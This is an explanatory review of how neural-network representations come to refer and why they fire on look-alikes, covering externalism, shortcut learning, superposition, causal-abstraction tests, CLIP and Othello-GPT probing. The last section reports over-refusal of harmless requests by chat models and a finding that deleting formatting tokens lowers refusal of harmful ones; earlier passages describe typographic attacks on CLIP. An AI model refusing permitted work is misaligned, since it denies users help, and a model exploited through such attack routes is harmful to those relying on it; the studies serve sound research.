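In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without any tuning. Researchers have trained models only on the moves of board games and found internal states that encode the board position and affect the model's output. Tracking the board helps the model predict the next legal move. This is good evidence that prediction can produce states about whatever generates the text. But board games are an unusually favourable case, because no collection of sentences determines what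 is in a field the way a list of moves completely determines the position on a board.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some states are about something outside language, not what they are about. A researcher could accept all of it and still misname every state she finds. In a footnote to the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière call traditional worries about whether content is determinate "misguided" once theories of content serve as scientific explanations, so they do not try to choose between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". In their summary, they add that a model's training is so unlike a human life that its states may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, which match no human concept.

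### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) starts instead from a model's words, and adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

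Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one sentence. Everything of substance he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it does so through a history of use, in which speakers passed the name from one to another, rather than through Luke's knowledge or experience. This is a form of externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

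Present-day experts can also help fix reference. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they have still said something false, because ordinary speakers use "beech" to mean whatever tree the experts mean by it.

On this view, a model's inputs are words that already have such histories, so a model can write about apples without being able to tell them from oranges. It does need to belong to the community of people who use the word. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that models belong, but they think models are more like Luke than like the ants, because models use language in ordinary ways.

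They consider two reasons to deny that models can refer. Perhaps a speaker must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". But language models are best at learning such connections between words. Or perhaps a speaker must intend to refer to the right thing. If that means intending to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke would also fail to refer to Peano, because his beliefs about "Peano" describe Gödel.

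### Water that isn't water

Putnam's best-known example, which Mandelkern and Linzen also use, distinguishes what a word refers to from what its user can recognise. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the two populations have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Still, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each population has been using it for the liquid on its own planet.

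Suppose that a visitor from Earth fills a glass from a Twin Earth lake and says "this is water". She is wrong, although her eyes and brain are working normally and she could not have noticed the difference. If the state in her brain refers to the same thing as her word, then it is about H₂O, and a perfect look-alike has triggered it. Mistaking a donkey for a horse is an easier case, because the two animals look different.

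Suppose the two planets' libraries match word for word, and a company on each planet trains a language model on its library, using the same procedure and the same random starting weights. The finished models will be identical. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about words, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. An interpretability researcher couldn't find out which is which with any probe or intervention, and would have to know where the training text came from.

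### From the model's words to its states

Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer, and leave aside whether the model itself does. Their argument does not transfer easily to internal states. People have used the word "beech" to talk about beeches for centuries, deferring to botanists about which trees it applies to, but nobody has used a direction in activation space this way.

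Suppose a model has a single state for elms and beeches and uses the surrounding phrasing to choose between the two words. On the externalist view, its words "elm" and "beech" still refer to different trees. But on theories that rely on information and use, the state is about both trees, because it carries the same information about both and later layers use it in the same way for both. A researcher who saw the state fire before the word "beech" and named it "beech" would have made a naming error, even if the word itself refers only to beeches.

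Coelho Mollo and Millière reason in the opposite direction. They argue that training gives internal states their content, and that outputs get their meaning from the states that help produce them. So one argument could fail while the other succeeded. Anyone who wants to name an internal state after what it represents needs Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, or one like it.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) tries to connect the two levels. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can tie the word "Paris" to the city, but objects that the chain doesn't explain how a model brings up information about Paris, France, when the conversation could have been about Paris, Texas. To explain this, Rhee introduces the referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction through which an expression comes to refer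 to a particular subject. Humans build these profiles partly from perception and memory, but a language model has only the traces that these leave in text, which training turns into numerical relations spread across many weights and activations.

To measure a profile, a researcher could test whether a model keeps the two cities apart, accepts a correction, and returns to the right city later in the conversation. She could also check whether the internal states involved are stable and affect the output. A profile has many parts, so a model could have more or less of one, which would make reference a matter of degree. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language, and treats findings such as features that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence for it.

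But a profile does not determine what it is about. Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel, and only the history of the name makes it about Peano. Likewise, even if a model had a very full profile for "horse", the donkey puzzle would remain.

### Auditing a claim of grounding

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose a set of measurements in place of a theory of meaning. An auditor first declares what each symbol is supposed to mean and how to measure the distance *d* between two meanings. The system encodes a symbol σ as an internal representation, Φ(σ), and a readout *A* turns that representation into a meaning. The error for the symbol is

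ε(σ) = d(A(Φ(σ)), I(σ))

where I(σ) is the meaning the auditor declared. An error of zero is a perfect match. The auditor then reports results under six headings.

| Heading | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether the mechanisms belong to the system, and whether it learned them |
| Preservation | Whether single symbols have their declared meanings |
| Correlational faithfulness | Whether combinations of symbols have their declared meanings |
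| Etiological faithfulness | Whether a mechanism contributes to success, and whether training or evolution kept it for that reason |
| Robustness | How far meanings shift when the auditor disturbs the input or the representation |
| Compositionality | Whether the meaning of a combination follows from the system's own meanings for its parts |

Quigley and Maynard tried this on a simple agent in a grid world. The agent interpreted six individual symbols accurately, and its largest error was 0.098, for WEST. But it failed on a combination they had withheld. Combining its own interpretations by the declared rule would have given the right answer, so it failed because it departed from that rule, not because it misunderstood the symbols.

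The authenticity check matters for probes because a readout that the auditor supplies, such as a horse probe, counts as part of the measuring instrument, not the system.

The audit was less successful on the condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière need most. In the grid world, and in a pilot on pretrained word vectors, Quigley and Maynard found evidence that a mechanism contributed to present performance, but they could not certify that selection had kept it for that contribution. They also leave the Twin Earth problem unresolved. If one auditor declared that "water" means H₂O and another that it means any clear, drinkable liquid, they could reach different results about the same model. As Quigley and Maynard acknowledge, agreement with the declared meaning may show only that the system conforms to the analyst's choice.

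### What did the judges reward?

Sceptics can accept that text carries information about the world but deny that training gives a model's states the function of carrying it. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2023) compares language models with the frog. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies, whereas training favours a model whose text people approve of. On this view, the model is connected to the world only through the people who rate its answers.

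*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the more specific claim that states in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. When the people who judge the model's answers during fine-tuning are mistaken, the effect is the same as that of the mistaken captions in the cow example. If they believe the popular legend that the number of raised hooves on an equestrian statue shows how the rider died, they will prefer answers that repeat it, and training will reward those answers as much as true ones.

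A frog is fed only if it catches a real fly, but a model gets its full reward for a falsehood that the judge believes. This is a serious problem for the argument from preference tuning, though a defender could reply that the judges' beliefs are just one more link in the causal chain, like the image on the frog's retina. It is less of a problem for systems whose training depends on physical success. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. They think training selects some of these models' states because they help choose actions that change the world in the intended way. These models learn from images and movements as well as text.

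Cojocariu also claims more broadly that grounding requires an organism's own encounters with the world. A cat tracking a mouse has grounding without any language, and a child gets it from encounters with cats before learning the word "cat". If this is right, no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded model from one that is only very fluent. But Luke never encountered Peano, and people often refer to others who died long before they were born, so the requirement cannot apply to each word separately.

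Even if the objection about judges is correct, a model's states could still be about something. Researchers may have given a state the wrong name, as with the captions. A state they called "true" would then be about what the judges accept, and firing on the legend of the hooves would be correct. The state would fire the same way under either reading on statements the judges got right, so a researcher would have to test it on the ones they got wrong.

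## Why does training produce concepts that fire on look-alikes?

Judges who believe a legend and captioners who mistake cows for horses both put errors into a model's training data. But a network can also learn to respond to look-alikes from error-free data, and there are two main explanations. One is that the network learns an easier cue that accompanies the target in the training examples. The other is that the network stores two concepts in overlapping directions, so one partly activates the other.

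Researchers call the first of these shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it as relying on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. If every horse in the training photographs stands on grass and no other animal does, a network can recognise horses by the grass. Its mistakes will appear only when a photograph shows a horse on a beach or a cow in a meadow.

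### Two cues that always agree

Even when two cues are equally reliable, training can favour one of them. Suppose a small classifier has to separate horses from other animals using two numbers. The first measures grass, and is +3 for every horse and −3 for every other animal. The second measures the animal's outline, and is +1 for every horse and −1 for every other animal. Either number is enough to classify every animal correctly, and the two differ only in size.

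A logistic classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It then turns the score into a probability of "horse", *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If both weights start at zero, the probability is 50% for every animal. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Here, each training example changes a weight in proportion to

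(*y* − *p*) × *x*

where *y* is 1 for a horse and 0 for any other animal, and *x* is the value of that weight's cue. The first factor is the same for both weights, and *x* is three times as large for grass. So every step changes the grass weight three times as much as the outline weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives weights of 0.15 and 0.05, and they stay in the ratio 3:1 from then on.

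The cues' contributions to the score differ even more than their weights, because each weight is multiplied by its cue. After the first step, grass contributes 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 to a horse's score and outline contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9:1. A cow in a meadow scores 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the classifier labels it a horse. When training has raised the probability of "horse" to 99% for the horses in the training set, the classifier will assign a 97.5% probability that the cow is a horse.

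The training data did not require the classifier to rely on grass. A classifier with a weight of zero on grass and 4.6 on outline would also label the training horses with 99% confidence, and it would be right about the cow. Both classifiers fit the data, so the starting weights and the sizes of the cues determined which one training produced. The same ambiguity arises when researchers fit a probe.

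As the classifier becomes more confident, *y* − *p* for a horse shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so the outline weight almost stops growing. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes gradient starvation, a related theoretical result for small networks. Gradient descent slows the learning of features relevant to the task, and the network ends up relying on less robust ones.

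The calculation depends on the cues always agreeing. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data in which two cues sometimes conflicted. Linear models relied on each cue roughly as much as an optimal classifier would, but networks with nonlinear layers did not. The paper distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the core cue was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut cue was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

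The same thing happened with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was a less reliable predictor than the square's. They also trained networks to classify birds photographed against land or water. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks more accurate on birds in unusual settings, such as waterbirds on land.

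### The horse with a copyright tag

The best-known real example also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older kind of image classifier, which feeds statistics about small patches of an image to a linear model. The classifier had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. On "horse" it scored 80.45 out of 100 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranked horse pictures above others, while a neural network tested for comparison scored 81.60.

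Lapuschkin and colleagues then used a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. For some horse pictures, the older classifier's score came mostly from the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers erased the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled that picture "horse".

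The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the shortcut worked as well in testing as in training. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

The tag cannot explain how the classifier recognised the other four-fifths of the horses. The researchers grouped the pictures by which pixels mattered and found that the classifier also responded to a horse with a rider, and to hurdles and other signs of a riding event. Its category was something like "horse and rider, or hurdle, or copyright tag", a real counterpart to "horse or cow at night", which philosophers invented to make a point about meaning.

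Erasing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. The two-cue classifier shows how earlier training could help. Suppose it starts with a weight of 3 on outline and zero on grass. When it reaches 99% confidence on its training horses, outline contributes 3.2 to the score and grass only 1.4, so it classifies the cow correctly. But grass overtakes outline if training continues to about 99.9% confidence.

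The neural network still learned at least one shortcut despite its earlier training. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane.

### Texture and shape

The copyright tag was an accident of one collection, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed a much more general shortcut, reliance on texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole image, on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the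 texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks in the main comparison chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

ImageNet gives a network little reason to learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could not relate parts of an image more than nine pixels apart. The correct label was still among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

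Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that it carried colour and bits of outline. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

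| | Texture smoothed away | Local shape destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture. If so, "texture" was the wrong name, because the conflict images mixed texture with small pieces of outline. Their method is also imperfect, since shuffling creates block edges that no natural photograph has. But the large gap between 28% and 76% suggests that the basic ResNet-50 depended on small details far more than people do. A donkey shares many of a horse's small details, so such a network could easily confuse the two.

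*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original conflict pictures were hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from every ImageNet label, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old set to 0.49 on a new set with clearer cues, where 0.5 means no preference. Two families of larger models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. However, the new set presents each cue in pure form, and a network that recognises both cues equally well might still follow texture when they conflict.

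*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found that standard image networks mostly followed texture on a small set of conflict images, though that result may share some of the original test's faults. What a network relies on also depends on the subject matter of its images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The 2018 result therefore describes only certain networks trained in a certain way.

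Language and audio models also learn shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents with access to tools, such as a search engine, learn to associate irrelevant cues with particular tools. An agent might, for example, open a calculator whenever a question contains a number, even when there is nothing to calculate. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026), researchers planted five misleading correlations in training recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts, so a misleading correlation in the data does not always produce a shortcut.

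### Concepts that share directions

The second explanation would apply even if a network had learned the right cue for every concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe, a model's activations encode more features than they have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than *d* concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one concept then produces a false reading on another, an effect researchers call interference.

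Suppose a network's "horse" and "donkey" directions both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) A photograph of a donkey activates only "donkey", at strength 5. The reading along "horse" is then 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, even though the photograph did not activate "horse". A horse detector with a threshold of 0.8 will therefore fire.

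The false reading may not reach the network's later layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that a network needs a nonlinear filter to limit interference. Suppose the next layer subtracts 1.5 from the reading and replaces any negative result with zero. The donkey's reading of 1.0 becomes zero, while a horse at strength 5 still gives 3.5. But if the photograph also contains a saddle and a hay bale, each as strong as the donkey and overlapping "horse" by the same amount, the readings add up to 3.0. The filter then outputs 1.5, so the later layers receive a weak "horse" signal from a photograph of a donkey.

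According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network can make such errors and still perform well if few concepts are active at once, so that most possible collisions never happen, and if the task tolerates small mistakes. Rare concepts are therefore the most likely to share directions. A concept that matters for safety may need its own direction, with less interference from other concepts.

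Most of the direct evidence comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggests that superposition will probably carry over to real networks, but expresses much less confidence that the exact arrangement of directions will. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), making features rarer in the data for such networks generally increased superposition and made the networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and concludes that superposition is enough to cause this weakness but may not be necessary for it. For large language models, Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts even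 when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

These experiments concern deliberate attacks, in which someone calculates the small change that will do the most damage, rather than ordinary inputs such as a photograph of a donkey. Crowding alone also does not explain why "horse" overlaps with "donkey" and not with "tax law". If a horse state misfires mainly on animals that look like horses, a shared cue is the more natural explanation. The two directions may also be close because horses and donkeys share real properties, in which case a lack of space may not be the cause.

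### Telling the causes apart

To test for a shortcut, a researcher can change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses this idea in its definition, which compares two features by how the model performs on examples where they conflict. *UNMASK* (2026) adapts the method to text. A language model reads training examples, proposes surface patterns the task doesn't require, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a computer can run. A second language model then rewrites examples so researchers can check whether the pattern affects the classifier's answer.

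Researchers can test the interference explanation numerically. In the donkey example, the overlap should add exactly 1.0 to the horse reading. If a researcher measured 2.0, the overlap would account for only half of it, and the rest might come from earlier layers that respond to long faces. She could also subtract the donkey component from the activation, which would reduce the horse reading to zero if interference were the whole cause. This test requires reliable directions for both concepts, which researchers often lack.

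Retraining could provide stronger evidence. If the network stays the same size and the misfires stop when horses are no longer correlated with grass in the training data, the cause was probably a shortcut. If the data stay the same and a wider layer stops the misfires, interference becomes more likely, because a wider layer has room for more separate directions. The second result would be less conclusive, since changing a network's size can also change which cues it learns.

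Adding labelled donkeys to the training set could fix the error but would not show which cause produced it, because it would penalise both a shortcut that donkeys share with horses and a harmful overlap between the two directions.

### How well do the remedies work?

Counterexamples eventually teach the two-cue classifier to follow the outline. Suppose that in one training photograph out of ten, the grass cue is wrong and the outline is still right. After the first step, grass still contributes about seven times as much as outline. The classifier then gets the counterexamples wrong, and those errors keep the grass weight from growing as much. In the long run, the contribution from grass settles near 1.1 while the contribution from outline keeps growing. With one counterexample in a hundred, the classifier learns to follow the outline much more slowly.

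For real networks, the best-documented remedy is to make the shortcut useless. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of the tests where shape and texture conflicted, up from 22%. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary pictures raised accuracy to 76.7%.

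Training on repainted pictures may improve shape recognition less than it seems to. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested ordinary networks on conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. This raised their shape scores by as much as training on repainted pictures had raised scores on the original test. The retrained networks may therefore have partly learned to ignore the background.

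Kim and colleagues give broader evidence that training can change which cues a network uses. They compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 on their cleaner set of images. Preference for shape rose when training used conflicting cues, distorted textures, or mixed or masked images. It also rose with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of a picture similarly. Training against deliberate attacks had no significant effect, which suggests that making a network robust to tiny changes does not make it rely more on an animal's overall shape. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that training against attacks lowers an indirect measure of superposition, so it might reduce interference while leaving shortcuts in place.

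These remedies are all easier to apply when the shortcut is known, but people would not recognise some of the cues that predict the label well. Automatic searches can help find them. In the audio study, the search found all four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned and reported no false ones, although it described one of them, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. The researchers had planted those correlations themselves, so they could tell that the list was complete.

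Removing one shortcut can also leave another. In the dataset of birds pictured against land or water, the obvious shortcut is the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the number of land birds was also a shortcut. Most of the birds are land birds, so a network that leans towards "land bird" will usually be right whatever the picture shows.

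## When a representation fires on a look-alike, what exactly has gone wrong?

A look-alike may make a state fire because the model learned a shortcut or because directions overlap. In either case, the model may have made a mistake, or the researchers may have misnamed the state. To find out which, the researchers have to change the state and observe the effects.

### Two symbols that count as the same

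*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how such interventions can test for misrepresentation. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of symbols and decides whether the same relation holds in both. Two hearts followed by two stars should get a "yes" because the symbols match in both pairs, and so should a heart and a star followed by a moon and a sun, because the symbols differ in both pairs. Two hearts followed by a moon and a sun should get a "no".

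A simple method uses three comparisons. Let B₁ be 1 if the first two symbols are the same and 0 if they differ, and define B₂ the same way for the last two. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A neural network has no part labeled B₂, so a researcher has to find a state that plays the same role.

The paper includes a small hand-built network in which this is easy. Each symbol enters as a number, and two neurons compare the third number with the fourth. One computes max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and the other max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃). If the numbers are equal, both neurons output 0. If *x*₃ is 2 and *x*₄ is 7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 5. Together, the two neurons carry B₂.

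To check that the network uses the two neurons this way, a researcher can copy their values from one run into another. Given 5, 5, 2, 7, the network should answer "no", since only the first pair matches. She then runs it on 1, 4, 3, 3, where both neurons are zero, and pastes those zeros into the first run. If the neurons stand for "the last two are the same", the answer should change to "yes", even though the last two inputs are still 2 and 7.

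The network carries out the three-step method if interventions like this always have the effect that the method predicts. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the simple method, *i* is a change to the network and ω(*i*) is the matching change to the method. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of B₁, B₂ and the answer. When the equation holds, the method is a causal abstraction of the network. In a network that had learned the task from examples, Geiger and colleagues found no set of neurons that played the part of B₂. They found it only after rotating the activation space, which means that it lay along directions that combined several neurons.

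Now suppose the trained network makes one mistake. When the last two symbols are a club and a spade, the state that carries B₂ takes the value it normally has for identical symbols. Given two hearts followed by a club and a spade, the network answers "yes" when it should answer "no". According to the paper, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents the club and spade as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong answer. A researcher could check this explanation by setting the state to "different" and seeing whether the answer becomes "no".

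This verdict still doesn't follow from the test. A second method, in which B₂ means "the same, or a club and then a spade", matches the network perfectly. By the paper's definition, the network strictly carries out this second method, and on that reading its internal state is never wrong, which is the disjunction problem again. The paper suggests preferring the first method anyway, because it is simpler and because a larger system containing the network might treat the answer about the club and spade as an error and correct it.

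How much weight to give a description's simplicity depends on how many exceptions it has. With ten symbols there are 100 ordered pairs, and if "the same" describes the state correctly on 99 of them, it is reasonable to call the other one an error. If the state took the value for "same" on 30 of the 90 pairs that differ, the researcher should ask what those 30 have in common. If the two symbols in each pair have similar outlines, "looks the same" is a better name, and she can test it on a new pair, such as the letter O and a zero. But no new pair could help her choose between "the same" and "the same, or a club and then a spade", because those descriptions differ only on the pair she has already tested.

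### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found CLIP neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responded to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". OpenAI also described a finance neuron that responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

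Such neurons make the model easy to fool. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it. To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues pasted words onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places, and ran a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the classifier's top answer was originally "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After they pasted the word "pizza" onto the photograph, the classifier gave 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "Chihuahua".

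| Text pasted on | Wrong answer it aimed for | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The classifier is wrong to label a dog with dollar signs on it a piggy bank, but it is less clear that the finance neuron is wrong. Dollar signs have to do with finance, so the neuron responded to something its name covers. The mistake came afterwards, when the classifier treated the neuron's activity as evidence for a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as representing something like topics. If they had called this one the "piggy bank" neuron, they would have wrongly attributed the classifier's error to it.

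CLIP's training also rewarded using the writing in images, since a photograph with the word "pizza" in it probably has a caption about pizza. *Pixels still beat text* pasted handwritten labels onto CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With the correct label on every picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) later located the stage at which writing in a picture begins to take effect in CLIP. In the versions studied, components called attention heads copy information from different parts of the picture into a single list of activations that serves as a summary. The researchers pasted a wrong label onto each picture and trained two sets of linear probes on the summary, one to identify the object and the other the written word. The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probes did badly in the early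 layers and improved sharply in the second half of the network, after a few heads that drew mostly on the patches with writing in them. At the last layer they were more than 99% accurate in every model tested.

Hufe and colleagues then switched off those heads, which made up at most 10.1% of the total. Accuracy on the mislabelled pictures rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. They also varied how much the heads drew on the picture, and the less the heads drew on it, the less the writing affected the answer. In many of these pictures, then, the network had enough information to identify the object, but the writing outweighed it. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing among captions that a user supplies, and some users prevented many of the mistakes by wording the captions better. When an apple has a note on it that reads "iPod", a choice between "apple"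 and "iPod" doesn't specify whether to report the object or the writing.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which one player places black discs and the other places white ones. Linear probes did poorly at reading from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white disc. Nonlinear probes did better, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites this result as evidence that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form. But Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes did well when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent.

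The choice of labels can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activation for one square is +1 if its disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's turns, and a white disc gives the reverse. If the turns alternate, the activation averages zero for both colours, so a linear probe for "black" that reads only this activation is right half the time.

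Giving a linear probe the current turn as an extra input doesn't solve the problem. If *r* is the activation and *t* is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, the disc is black whenever *r* × *t* = 1. No weighted sum of *r* and *t* can classify more than three of their four combinations correctly. A non-linear probe can multiply *r* by *t* and get all four right.

A researcher who found this state while looking only at positions with Black to move would name it "black disc". On White's turns it would seem to respond to white discs and miss black ones. But the model would have made no mistake, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. Finding a legal move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and colour matters only because it shows which ones those are. The evidence for a naming error is much stronger here than for the club and spade, because "mine"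 is as simple as "black" and removes every exception without needing an "or".

### Refusing to kill a Python process

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. One possibility is that the model has a state for harmfulness and the word "kill" activates it by mistake. Another is that this state correctly stays inactive and a later stage causes the refusal.

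Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish the two by reading the activations at two points in the prompt. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the user's words and mark where the request ends. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token. At each point they built a probe of the simple averaging kind, from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. The score of any other request, with activation *h*, was

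*s* = cos(*h*, average for refused harmful) − cos(*h*, average for accepted harmless)

A positive score means that the request is closer to the first group. These two groups alone cannot show whether the score measures harm or refusal, because the model refused every harmful request in them and accepted every harmless one. Separating the two requires cases where the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. At the end of the request, harmless requests that the model refused mostly fell with the harmless group, but at the last formatting token they fell with the refused group. Harmful requests that the model accepted showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly encodes harmfulness at the first point and refusal at the second.

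They also deleted the formatting tokens, and all three models refused fewer harmful requests. The last column of the table shows how many wrongly refused harmless requests scored on the harmless side at the end of the request.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | The same, without formatting tokens | Wrongly refused requests scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 100.0% |
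| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 91.6% |

The later stage seems to cause most over-refusals. But in Llama 3, about a fifth of the wrongly refused requests scored as harmful even at the first point, which suggests that the harmfulness state sometimes misfires too. These shares depend on using zero as the dividing line, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the best choice.

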